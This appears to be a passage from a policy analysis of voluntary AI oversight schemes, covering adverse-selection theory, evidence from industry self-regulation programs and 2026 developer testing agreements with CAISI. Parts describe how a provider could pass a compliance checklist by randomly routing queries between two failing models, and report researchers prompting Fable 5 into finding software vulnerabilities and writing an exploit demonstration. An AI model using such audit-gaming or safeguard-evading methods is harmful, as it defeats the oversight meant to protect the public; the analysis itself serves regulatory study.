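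An opt-in scheme could try something similar with audits. Suppose the invented scheme offered a strict-review tier that removes 80% of damages and a weak-review tier that removes 40%. The careful large firm would gain 8 in the strict tier and lose 8 in the weak one, while the careless firm would lose 44 in the strict tier and gain 8 in the weak one. Both would join, each in the tier meant for it, and the careless firm would still pay most of its own damages. Safeguards would be worth 80 to a developer, the same as with no scheme.

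In the insurance model, riskier customers end up with more cover, but in this model riskier firms end up with less protection, because careless firms dislike a strict audit more than they like the extra protection. Ball's plan would let private bodies compete on cost, methods and technical standards, but a certificate from any of them would bring the same safe harbor, however strict its audit. A careless firm could therefore get full protection from the most lenient body.

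Sorting customers this way also requires the seller to know what else they have bought. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revised the model so that insurers and customers could choose what to disclose. In their version a stable arrangement always exists, but high-risk and low-risk customers share one policy, and the high-risk customers buy extra cover elsewhere without disclosing it. A careless developer might do something similar by joining the weak tier and using contracts to make its business customers pay its remaining legal costs.

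### When the reckless don't want protection

We have assumed so far that a careless firm knows its expected damages and cares about them as much as anyone else would. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) instead considers reckless customers, like those Hemenway described, who are reluctant to buy insurance. In the model, they buy it only because cautious customers keep the price low.

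The formula can account for this if a developer counts only a fraction of its expected damages. Under weak review, the careless large firm joins only if it gives those damages at least 42% of their true weight. If its managers care little about lawsuits that may come years later, they will not pay for an audit, and only the careful firm will join. This favorable selection leaves the largest source of harm outside the scheme, as strict review does.

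The two theories predict different effects from raising the price. De Meza and Webb found that a tax on insurance drives out reckless customers, who had little interest in buying it, and can leave everyone better off. In the invented example, a higher compliance cost drives out the careful firm. But if the careless firm counted its damages at 45% of their true value, its gain from joining would be only about 3. An extra 5 in compliance costs would then drive it out, and the careful firm would stay.

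A government would therefore want to know how careless developers think about lawsuits before it set the scheme's fees. It should also be wary of the result that everyone can gain when careless developers leave, since those developers lose the liability shield but can still harm the public from outside the scheme.

### What staying out reveals

If careful firms usually join, outsiders might treat a refusal as a warning. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why this suspicion could push nearly every firm to take part. It describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the withheld facts are very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

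Suppose ten AI developers would earn safety grades from 1 to 10 in an audit. If none of them takes part, customers assume that each would earn the average grade, 5.5. Developers with grades of 6 and above therefore gain by taking the audit and publishing the result. The average of those left is now 3, so developers with grades of 4 and 5 take it as well. This continues until only the developer with a grade of 1 hasn't taken the audit, and customers can infer that it is the worst.

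The result depends on disclosure being free. Suppose the audit costs 20 and each extra grade in customers' eyes is worth 10 to a developer. An audit then pays only for developers more than two grades above the silent average. Those with grades of 6 to 10 still take it, but those with grades of 1 to 5 stay silent. Customers assume that each silent developer is a 3, so they can't tell the worst developer from one in the middle.

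It also depends on people noticing when a developer stays silent. A buyer knows when a salesman dodges a question, but the public mostly cannot tell whether CAISI asked a company for a model, or whether the company supplied the safeguard-free version that CAISI wanted. The unpublished framework under the June 2026 executive order has the same problem, because people cannot notice that a developer failed to come forward unless they know it had a model worth testing.

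Even when disclosure is cheap and visible, the best performers sometimes don't disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a corporate law site run from Columbia University, describes two studies. Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A famous AI company might likewise rely on its reputation and skip an audit that a lesser-known rival would welcome. If customers know that the best firms sometimes stay silent, a careless firm can do the same without being recognized as careless.

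### Whether a test can admit only the right firms

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) examine whether a regulator could design terms that every compliant firm accepts and every other firm refuses. They call this the perfect market outcome. Their regulator cannot see inside a model and has to judge it by how it behaves on a limited number of tests.

In this setup, a provider of AI models pays an entry fee and then receives a license. Test results determine how much the provider can earn under the license, up to a maximum. The regulator writes a menu of licenses, and each provider picks the one that suits it best. The menu succeeds if non-compliant providers can't expect to recover the fee under any license, and every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

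Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only when the set of non-compliant test behaviors is closed and convex. Closedness is a technical condition about borderline cases. Convexity means, roughly, that randomly mixing two non-compliant behaviors always gives another one. If the set is not convex, a provider can pass by randomly mixing non-compliant behaviors.

Suppose a rule fails any AI system that gives dangerous help in more than 1% of biology tests or more than 1% of hacking tests. One model does so in 1.5% of biology tests and no hacking tests, and another does so in 1.5% of hacking tests and no biology tests, so both fail. But a company that sends each question to one of the two models at random gives dangerous help about 0.75% of the time in each subject, so it passes without improving either model. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a regulator had a list of three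 forbidden patterns of results. A provider that mixed the three equally produced a pattern not on the list and obtained a license.

Audit checklists usually have this weakness. A system is non-compliant if it fails any item, and the set of non-compliant systems is typically not convex, even when the set that fails each item is. The regulator can treat all mixtures of these failures as failures too, but then it turns away some compliant firms. It can also choose a different measure, such as a weighted average across groups of users instead of the result for the worst-off group.

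The paper also gives a simpler example, in which a regulator ignores incentives and sets an ordinary pass-or-fail test. The fee is 15% of what a place in the market is worth. If the test wrongly passes more than 15% of non-compliant providers, applying is worth the fee for all of them, so they all apply. If the test is so strict that even a compliant provider has less than a 15% chance of passing, nobody applies. The first result resembles weak review in the five-firm example, and the second resembles the empty scheme that results when reviewers wrongly condemn careful firms.

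The better-designed menus sorted providers in experiments. In one, the regulator wanted to discourage bird-recognition models that relied on the background of a photograph, and the entry fee was 15. The license for a model trained to avoid this grew to the maximum of 250, while the provider of a model that relied on the background never recovered the fee. In another experiment, a fairness rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but providers with a gap of 0.5 could still find entry unprofitable because the regulator's measure overstated the gap. The tests used small image models and simulated data, which are much easier to judge than a frontier model.

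The theorem applies only partly to opt-in oversight. In Singh and colleagues' model, a provider that declines a license stays out of the market, so excluding the non-compliant protects the public. But a developer that declines an opt-in scheme keeps selling. Even if a perfect test ensured that every member deserved its certificate, most of the harm could therefore come from firms without one, as in the 12% case in the example. Singh and colleagues also assume that providers are rational, care only about expected profit and do not coordinate, and they warn that putting the burden of proof on providers may favor large incumbents.

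### Where the formula could go wrong

#### Developers may not know their own risk

The formula assumes that a developer can estimate *H* and *q*, which is doubtful for a new technology. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought that insurance customers didn't need precise self-knowledge. People who drink too much don't know exactly how it affects their own driving, but they know that drinkers as a group have more accidents. The model's results still hold as long as people's estimates are right on average. By this argument, the formula can apply to a developer that knows it has cut corners but doesn't know exactly how much harm will follow.

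The argument is weaker if the most dangerous companies make the largest errors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects overconfidence and the winner's curse to be common among AI developers because the industry is young and has many venture-funded startups. He adds that the prospect of a government bailout can distort a company's incentives much as being judgment-proof does, because both limit what it stands to lose. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in concluding that developers need insurers to correct them, though he reports that the company did not fund the research.

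An overconfident developer may stay out of a scheme because it sees little need for the shield. It may also join a strict scheme because it underestimates *q* and expects to pass the review. If the careless firm thought its chance of a serious finding was 30% when it was really 60%, it would expect to gain 16 and join. A strict scheme could therefore catch some careless developers that believe they are careful.

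#### Other gains may dominate

Existing American schemes offer little legal relief, so goodwill, *G*, may well determine whether a firm joins. If *s* is zero and every firm gains 30 from goodwill, the careful large firm and the careful small firm both join under weak review, each 6 better off, and the careless firm stays out. If *G* rises to 100, every firm except the open-weight one joins, and membership is then a weak indicator of how careful a company is.

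*G* also varies between companies for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that sells to federal agencies or has quarreled with the administration has more to gain from cooperating than one that has done neither. A careless company may want official goodwill more than a careful one, in case something goes wrong.

Part of *G* may be the chance to avoid a stricter law. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modeled voluntary environmental agreements in which a polluter agrees to clean up because it expects legislation otherwise. They found that such agreements could leave the environment better or worse off, depending on how serious the threat of legislation was, who had more bargaining power and how much it cost the government to raise money for subsidies. If the threat of AI legislation were weak, companies would accept only weak terms. Because a stricter law would apply to the whole industry, each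 company would also prefer that its rivals took the steps needed to prevent it. A disadvantage that affected only the companies that declined to join would avoid this problem.

#### The industry is very small

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so their individual quirks don't even out as they do among the thousands of customers in insurance theory. In the example, the careless large firm alone accounts for 36% of all expected harm, and the scheme's coverage falls from 48% to 12% if it stays out. It stays out when its chance of a serious finding passes 38%, and its own managers could easily misjudge that chance. A merger, a new chief executive or an argument with an official could affect coverage as much as the terms of the scheme.

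The formula treats each developer's decision as separate, but the industry is so small that companies also watch each other. Part of the cost of compliance may be the sales a developer loses while it waits for reviewers and a rival does not. For example, compliance might cost the careful large firm 20 if the careless firm also joins, and 30 if the careless firm stays out. Under weak review, both join. Under strict review, the careless firm stays out, which turns the careful firm's gain of 8 into a loss of 2, so it stays out too. In this example, stricter review reduces the scheme's coverage from 48% to zero.

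## Who joined voluntary programs in other industries

Riskier firms gain more from joining a voluntary program when the reward rises with risk faster than the expected loss from a bad finding (the sorting condition). Several researchers have studied voluntary programs for chemical companies, websites, power companies and factories, comparing the firms that joined with those that stayed out. Their results offer a rough check on the condition because the programs differed in what members received and how closely anyone examined them.

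### Programs that offered mainly reputation

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in October 1989, when few people thought well of the industry. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade association, made the program a condition of membership. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA did not require outside checks, and it had never expelled a member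 for neglecting the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry in a sample of about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the chemicals that factories report releasing, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and counted a company as dirty if its factories emitted more.

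In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than their peers, were larger, were in dirtier lines of business, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that MBA students recognized. Membership was more strongly related to a company's size and line of business than to how dirty it was compared with its peers. The estimates imply that a company with a 10% chance of being a member would have had a chance of about 14% if it had been one standard deviation dirtier than its peers, and about 22% if either its size or the dirtiness of its line of business had been one standard deviation higher.

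King and Lenox give several reasons why such companies might join. A large, well-known chemical company suffers more than a small one when the industry has a bad name, so it may join even if others do nothing. A dirty company may want to learn from cleaner ones. Membership also gives it a kind of informal insurance, because after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it was following accepted practice. Only the insurance motive resembles that of a careless AI developer who joins for a legal shield.

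Joining did not seem to make companies cleaner. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of emission reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led critics to concentrate on non-members. In most of their other estimates, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers. But this difference was not statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence of moral hazard is weak.

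The membership also didn't deteriorate over time. Companies that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 were much like existing members, and clean companies did not leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones. Unlike the low-cost members of the Massachusetts health plans, the CMA's cleaner members may have had little reason to leave, since the program cost them little and the CMA also lobbied for them.

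The study's main weakness is its measure of pollution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox raise this possibility and also note that their industry categories group some quite different factories together.

The industry responded that the program had changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its representative as saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required third-party verification. This does not contradict the results for the 1990s, but those results may not apply to the later program. A later study of ten years of chemical-industry data, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, suggests that firms joined to keep the program going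 rather than for benefits that only members received. If so, the search for informal insurance would explain less of the membership than King and Lenox's account implies.

The US Energy Department's greenhouse gas registry had even fewer checks. Under a 1992 law, companies could voluntarily report their emission reductions to the government. They could also report on individual projects, so a power company could list a new wind farm and omit a coal plant that was running longer hours.

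The comparison group was electric utilities that did not report. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, which describes an early version of the research, emissions rose at about 60% of the participating companies over eight years, while emissions at the companies that stayed out tended to fall from their 1995 level. The published version, Kim and Lyon's *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011), compared the reductions that companies reported with their actual emissions and found that participants reported selectively. However, a utility's emissions depend on how much electricity its customers use, so a company in a fast-growing region could have rising emissions without being careless, and might also be more eager for good publicity.

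The U.S. Department of Energy later added rules on certification and verification, but in May 2025 it moved to rescind them (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). Without verification, a company whose total emissions are rising has no reason to fear that the registry will reveal the increase.

### Entry checks and expulsion

Two competing privacy seals allow a more direct comparison, since websites could display either one to reassure visitors about how they handled data, but the issuers examined applicants differently. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

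Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the holders of each seal with other popular websites, about half a million in all. He measured risk using test results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, installed the software they offered and gave each sign-up form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed. SiteAdvisor found 50 of the 924 TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the sites without a TRUSTe seal. The gap remained after Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and type, and also when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail such tests.

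One of TRUSTe's certified members made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes by posing as a printer driver. TRUSTe was unlikely to catch such members. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and required no member to change its practices as a result.

BBBOnLine did better, with only 3 of its 287 certified sites failing, or about 1%. At the other sites' failure rate, about seven would have failed. Edelman could not rule out that the difference was due to chance, so the result is better evidence that BBBOnLine avoided adverse selection than that it attracted unusually careful sites. BBBOnLine's thoroughness also kept it small. It had issued only 631 certificates, compared with TRUSTe's roughly 1,550 members in early 2006. It had a backlog of applicants and eventually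 closed to new ones.

TRUSTe's record appears to have worsened as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. Edelman argues that reputable companies founded the seal and gave it a good name, and less reputable ones then took advantage of it before the public noticed. But he had no tests from the 1990s, so he judged past members by how their sites behaved at the time of his study. A site that was honest when it joined and turned bad later would count as untrustworthy from the start.

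TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the paper circulated, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That shows TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it checked the right things or that its applicants were typical of other websites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test for the practices that TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that most people take a seal as a sign of generally good behavior. He also disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same result for TRUSTe.

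In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared the environmental programs of four trade associations, including Responsible Care. Their results suggest that a program is less likely to attract heavy polluters if it explicitly threatens to expel members. But the comparison covers only four programs, which also differed in their industries and requirements, so it cannot isolate the effect of the expulsion rule. Associations also have reasons to avoid expelling members, because they lose the membership fees and because antitrust law restricts how far competitors may penalize each other for breaking a joint agreement.

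Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a single company has little incentive to police its rivals. Jennifer Nash, writing on trade associations' environmental codes, points out that only industries with a reputation for being unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control have adopted them. Companies may therefore value a code most when outsiders are least likely to believe their claims about themselves.

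### Permits for power plants

Starting in 1995, the US Acid Rain Program required the 263 dirtiest large generating units in the country to hold a permit, called an allowance, for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. Most other units had until 2000, but a "substitution" rule let power companies enter some of them early. The government gave each volunteered unit a number of allowances based on its past emissions, and the owner could sell any it didn't use or apply them to its other plants. In theory this would lower the total cost of reducing pollution, because companies would volunteer the units that could reduce it cheaply, and those reductions would replace more expensive ones at other units.

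Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the units that joined with eligible units that did not. In the working-paper version, Montero identified 620 eligible units, of which 182 (29%) opted in. Emissions at the other 438 had been rising steadily, while emissions at the units that joined had been falling since the 1980s, mostly for reasons unconnected with the program. Many plants had switched to low-sulfur coal from Wyoming because railroads had cut the price of carrying it to the Midwest.

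The government based the allowances on emission rates from 1990 or earlier. It had already tightened the formula after environmental groups complained that it was too generous, but the formula could not account for later changes in the coal market. A power company knew which of its units now emitted less than the allowances would cover, so it could volunteer those units, change nothing and keep the surplus.

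Montero estimated that in 1995 the volunteers received about 250,000 more allowances than they would have needed if the program had not existed, nearly a fifth of all the allowances they were given. Each surplus allowance let some other unit emit an extra ton, then or later. The volunteers also cut emissions by about 226,000 tons, with a plausible range of 74,000 to 378,000. Those cuts saved money but did not reduce total pollution, because each ton avoided freed an allowance for use elsewhere. Montero concluded that the harm from the surplus allowances tended to outweigh the savings.

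The surplus was also the strongest influence on who joined. In one of his models, a coal-fired unit with average characteristics had a 32% chance of opting in. If its surplus was one standard deviation larger, the chance rose to 84%.

Other owners joined to avoid stricter limits on nitrogen oxides that would otherwise apply later. Certain boilers that entered by January 1995 were permanently exempt from these limits, even if they withdrew after one year. Some owners enrolled units for this exemption even though the units would be well short of sulfur allowances, and Montero expected those units to leave in 1996.

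Only three plants had joined a companion scheme for industrial plants, apparently because cutting emissions and taking part cost more than the allowances would sell for.

This adverse selection differed from the chemical industry's because the volunteers were on average cleaner than the 263 units the law already covered, and their emissions were falling. They were the wrong participants because the government's formula was most generous to them. Units with rising emissions stayed out, as the riskiest firms do in the second of the two worries about opt-in schemes, but only until 2000, when the law would cover them anyway.

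Montero's figures depend on an estimate of what the volunteers would have emitted without the program. He assumed that changes before 1993 had nothing to do with joining and that changes after 1993 were due to it, apart from those his statistical model could attribute to other causes. His verdict also depends on hindsight. In an earlier paper, *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation*, he found that the surplus allowances might not have outweighed the savings if the rule were judged by what people knew in advance, because the extent of the switch to Wyoming coal was a surprise. The surplus also had only a small effect on the whole market, since it equaled about 7% of the 3.4 million allowances that companies had saved by the end of 1995.

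He also reports that two studies of voluntary energy conservation schemes found strong adverse selection, while Arora and Cason found none in the 33/50 program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals.

### Relief from inspections and fines

A plant that volunteered for Mexico's Clean Industry program underwent an audit and agreed to correct any faults by a set date. In return, environmental inspectors did not fine the plant for those faults while it corrected them. The plant received a certificate when it had finished.

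Blackman and colleagues (2010) compared participants in the program with other Mexican plants, using fines as their measure of risk. They found that the threat of fines drove plants to join, so the program attracted relatively dirty ones. After the plants earned their certificates, however, inspectors fined them at about the same rate as similar plants that had never joined. Fines are an imperfect measure because inspectors must visit a plant and find a violation before fining it, so a dirty plant that they ignore looks clean in the data.

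The sorting condition suggests why dirty plants volunteered even though the program had a real entry audit. An audit discourages careless firms only if a bad result harms them. Here a bad finding did a plant little harm, because the program existed to let plants correct faults without a fine, so the plants with the most faults had the most to gain. Attracting those plants was the right result for the government, but their improvement didn't last.

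The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy applies the same idea to single violations. A company that discovers a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty, though the EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. The safe harbor for self-reported violations in *Frontier AI Auditing* closely resembles this policy.

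In 2004, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies had reported under the EPA's self-reporting policy with those the agency had found through its usual enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork. Short and Toffel later found that facilities were more likely to report violations if inspectors had recently visited or were watching them closely. Both studies are limited because nobody can count the violations that companies discovered but did not report. Together, they suggest that companies are selective about which violations they report, and that they report more when they think inspectors may find out anyway.

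### A liability shield for anti-terrorism products

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to the liability protection that AI developers have sought. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks because companies were reluctant to sell security products that might fail in a terrorist attack and expose them to ruinous lawsuits. A seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for approval of a product, which caps the seller's liability after an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A higher level of approval gives the seller a presumed complete defense, which a claimant can overcome by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

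The department asks for evidence that a product works, so sellers of poor products should have difficulty getting approval. Approved sellers have included makers of screening equipment, security-guard companies and operators of sports venues. But a list of approvals leaves out companies that considered applying and decided against it, so it cannot show whether sellers of weaker products stayed away. Terrorist attacks are also too rare to show whether approved products are better than the rest. The liability shield is worth more to companies that expect more lawsuits after an attack, which is probably why stadiums find it attractive. A company may expect many lawsuits because it is careless or because it protects large crowds.

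The Act may also protect companies that never applied under it. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the Act protected it from the victims' claims because its security contractor held an approval. The parties settled before the courts ruled on this. SB 813 as first drafted would have similarly protected companies that deployed certified AI products.

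### How the results sort

| Program | Main reward | Who joined | Checks and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Reputation | Larger, better-known and dirtier companies | Self-assessment; no expulsions for neglecting the codes |
| Greenhouse gas registry | Reputation | Utilities whose emissions were mostly rising | Very few |
| TRUSTe seal | Reputation | Twice the usual share of untrustworthy websites | Mostly self-assessment; two revocations in ten years |
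| BBBOnLine seal | Reputation | Websites of average or better quality | Detailed evaluation before entry |
| Acid Rain Program | Permits worth money | Units that already emitted less than their allowances assumed | Continuous monitoring of emissions; free to withdraw |
| Clean Industry, Mexico | Relief from fines | Dirtier plants under pressure from inspectors | Audit before certification, with no fines for faults corrected on time |
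| EPA Audit Policy | Lower penalties | Companies reporting mostly minor violations | Conditions on each report; inspections in the background |
| SAFETY Act | Limits on lawsuits | Security companies and venues; no comparison with those that stayed out | Government review of evidence before approval |

Three of the four reputation programs in the table attracted worse firms than average, and those three had hardly any checks. The sorting condition predicts this, because a good reputation is worth most to a company that outsiders would otherwise distrust, and such a company risks little by joining if it is unlikely to be exposed. BBBOnLine offered much the same reward but checked its applicants, and it did not have this problem. Lenox and Nash's results on expulsion are consistent with this pattern.

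The programs that offered relief are harder to classify. In the Acid Rain Program, the government gave too many emission allowances to units that knew more than it did about their future emissions. Careless reporting was not the problem, because the program monitored emissions continuously. Mexico's program attracted the plants that most needed regulators' attention, because inspectors made staying out expensive.

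These comparisons involve different industries, decades and measures, and no researcher assigned rules to programs at random. A program with strict entry checks may also have had more scrupulous managers, or an industry with less to hide. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on his work, similarly reports that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from advocacy groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. King also credits the Responsible Care research with helping to improve the program.

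### What carries over to AI

The lesson about strict checks probably transfers best to AI, because AI developers and chemical companies share the incentives behind it. A voluntary AI scheme that lets developers assess themselves and never removes anyone would attract developers with something to hide. The Mexican result also indicates that a thorough examination is not enough if a bad result has no consequences for the developer. Because CAISI does not pass or fail models, a careless developer risks little by joining unless a poor result becomes known.

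Regulators in the Acid Rain Program used emission data that were at least five years old when the program began, and a change in coal prices made the data misleading. An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake, because AI capabilities change faster than power plants do. If it based a developer's relief on the developer's past models, it could reward precautions already taken or leave newer models unexamined.

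The statistical methods carry over to AI much less well. King and Lenox could detect a modest relationship between pollution and membership because they had about 1,500 companies. Edelman had 287 BBBOnLine sites and still could not tell whether they were better than average. With so few frontier developers, one more careless member could reverse any comparison between members and non-members.

Risk is just as hard to measure. American factories have to report their toxic releases every year, and King and Lenox could compare each one with others of the same size in the same business. AI developers file no equivalent reports. Few harms have been clearly traced to one developer's carelessness, and the most serious possible harms may not have happened. Capability tests don't measure how careful a developer is. Researchers would also struggle to find a fair comparison for a company whose models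 have only two or three close rivals.

The nuclear power industry may be a better guide than the chemical industry, although it offers no comparison between joiners and non-joiners. It has few companies, and a serious accident at one would harm the others. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had done much to reduce the risk of accidents. They attribute its success partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

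King and Lenox also point out that government regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival. AI developers compete intensely, and no comparable regulator backs CAISI.

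## Which large American developers joined, and under what pressure

CAISI has no strong regulator behind it and cannot protect anyone from a lawsuit, yet most of the largest American AI developers have agreed to let it test their models. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The first four also have testing agreements with CAISI, as does Microsoft, which did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia have no confirmed testing agreement.

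### The record of joining

| Date | Scheme | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| May 5, 2026 | Testing agreements with CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI (Anthropic and OpenAI continued on new terms) |
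| August 4, 2026 | Briefing on the framework under the June executive order | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies attended |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the two earlier agreements to August 2024. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists the accord's six signers.

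Attendance at the August briefing shows which companies were interested in the framework, but not which joined. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to share the details only with a select group of companies that might take part. Some cooperation was still public. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Forlini did not name Google among the attendees, but *Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, cites a report that the administration had invited it.

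Meta's position is the least clear. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relied on a New York Times report, described Meta on June 24 as the only major American developer that had not agreed to government review. Officials had been pressing it by email. A Meta spokesman said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had overlooked Meta when it reported that every major American frontier lab now took part in voluntary testing.

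It is unclear whether Meta ever signed a testing agreement with CAISI. It attended the August briefing and signed the accord, but neither is known to commit it to testing.

The Next Web suggested that Meta might want to keep its newest designs secret after spending so much on them, and noted that a breach had already put some of its training secrets at risk. These reasons have little to do with how dangerous Meta's models are, so the company's delay is weak evidence that the riskiest firms stay out.

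### Why they joined for so little

Joining brings developers no legal protection, but the testing itself is one reason to join. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) several early versions of the system it uses to stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. NIST says the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which few private testers could offer.

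Microsoft's explanation was more about reputation. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the UK's AISI.

Companies that join early may also influence later rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing, although the June order had given the main role to the NSA. It had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then, OpenAI had worked with CAISI for two years. It may think CAISI's staff are the best testers, but it would also benefit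 from having a familiar examiner in charge.

Access to government customers is a less convincing motive. Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, but early in 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary then outlined a six-month phaseout of the government's use of Anthropic's tools. CAISI membership did not protect Anthropic's government sales, so a company that joined mainly to win federal contracts would be taking a risk.

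Official pressure probably mattered more. A day before the May agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than that, so the reports cannot have prompted the agreements, but the companies may already have known what officials were discussing. This would fit Segerson and Miceli's model of polluters that volunteer because they expect legislation. The order Trump signed in June was voluntary, but the agreements may not be the reason, since his administration generally opposed new regulation.

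### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after the executive order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

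On the evening of Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. Its letter gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

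The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It said it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

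Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It was unclear why only Anthropic had received such an order, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it because of the Pentagon dispute.

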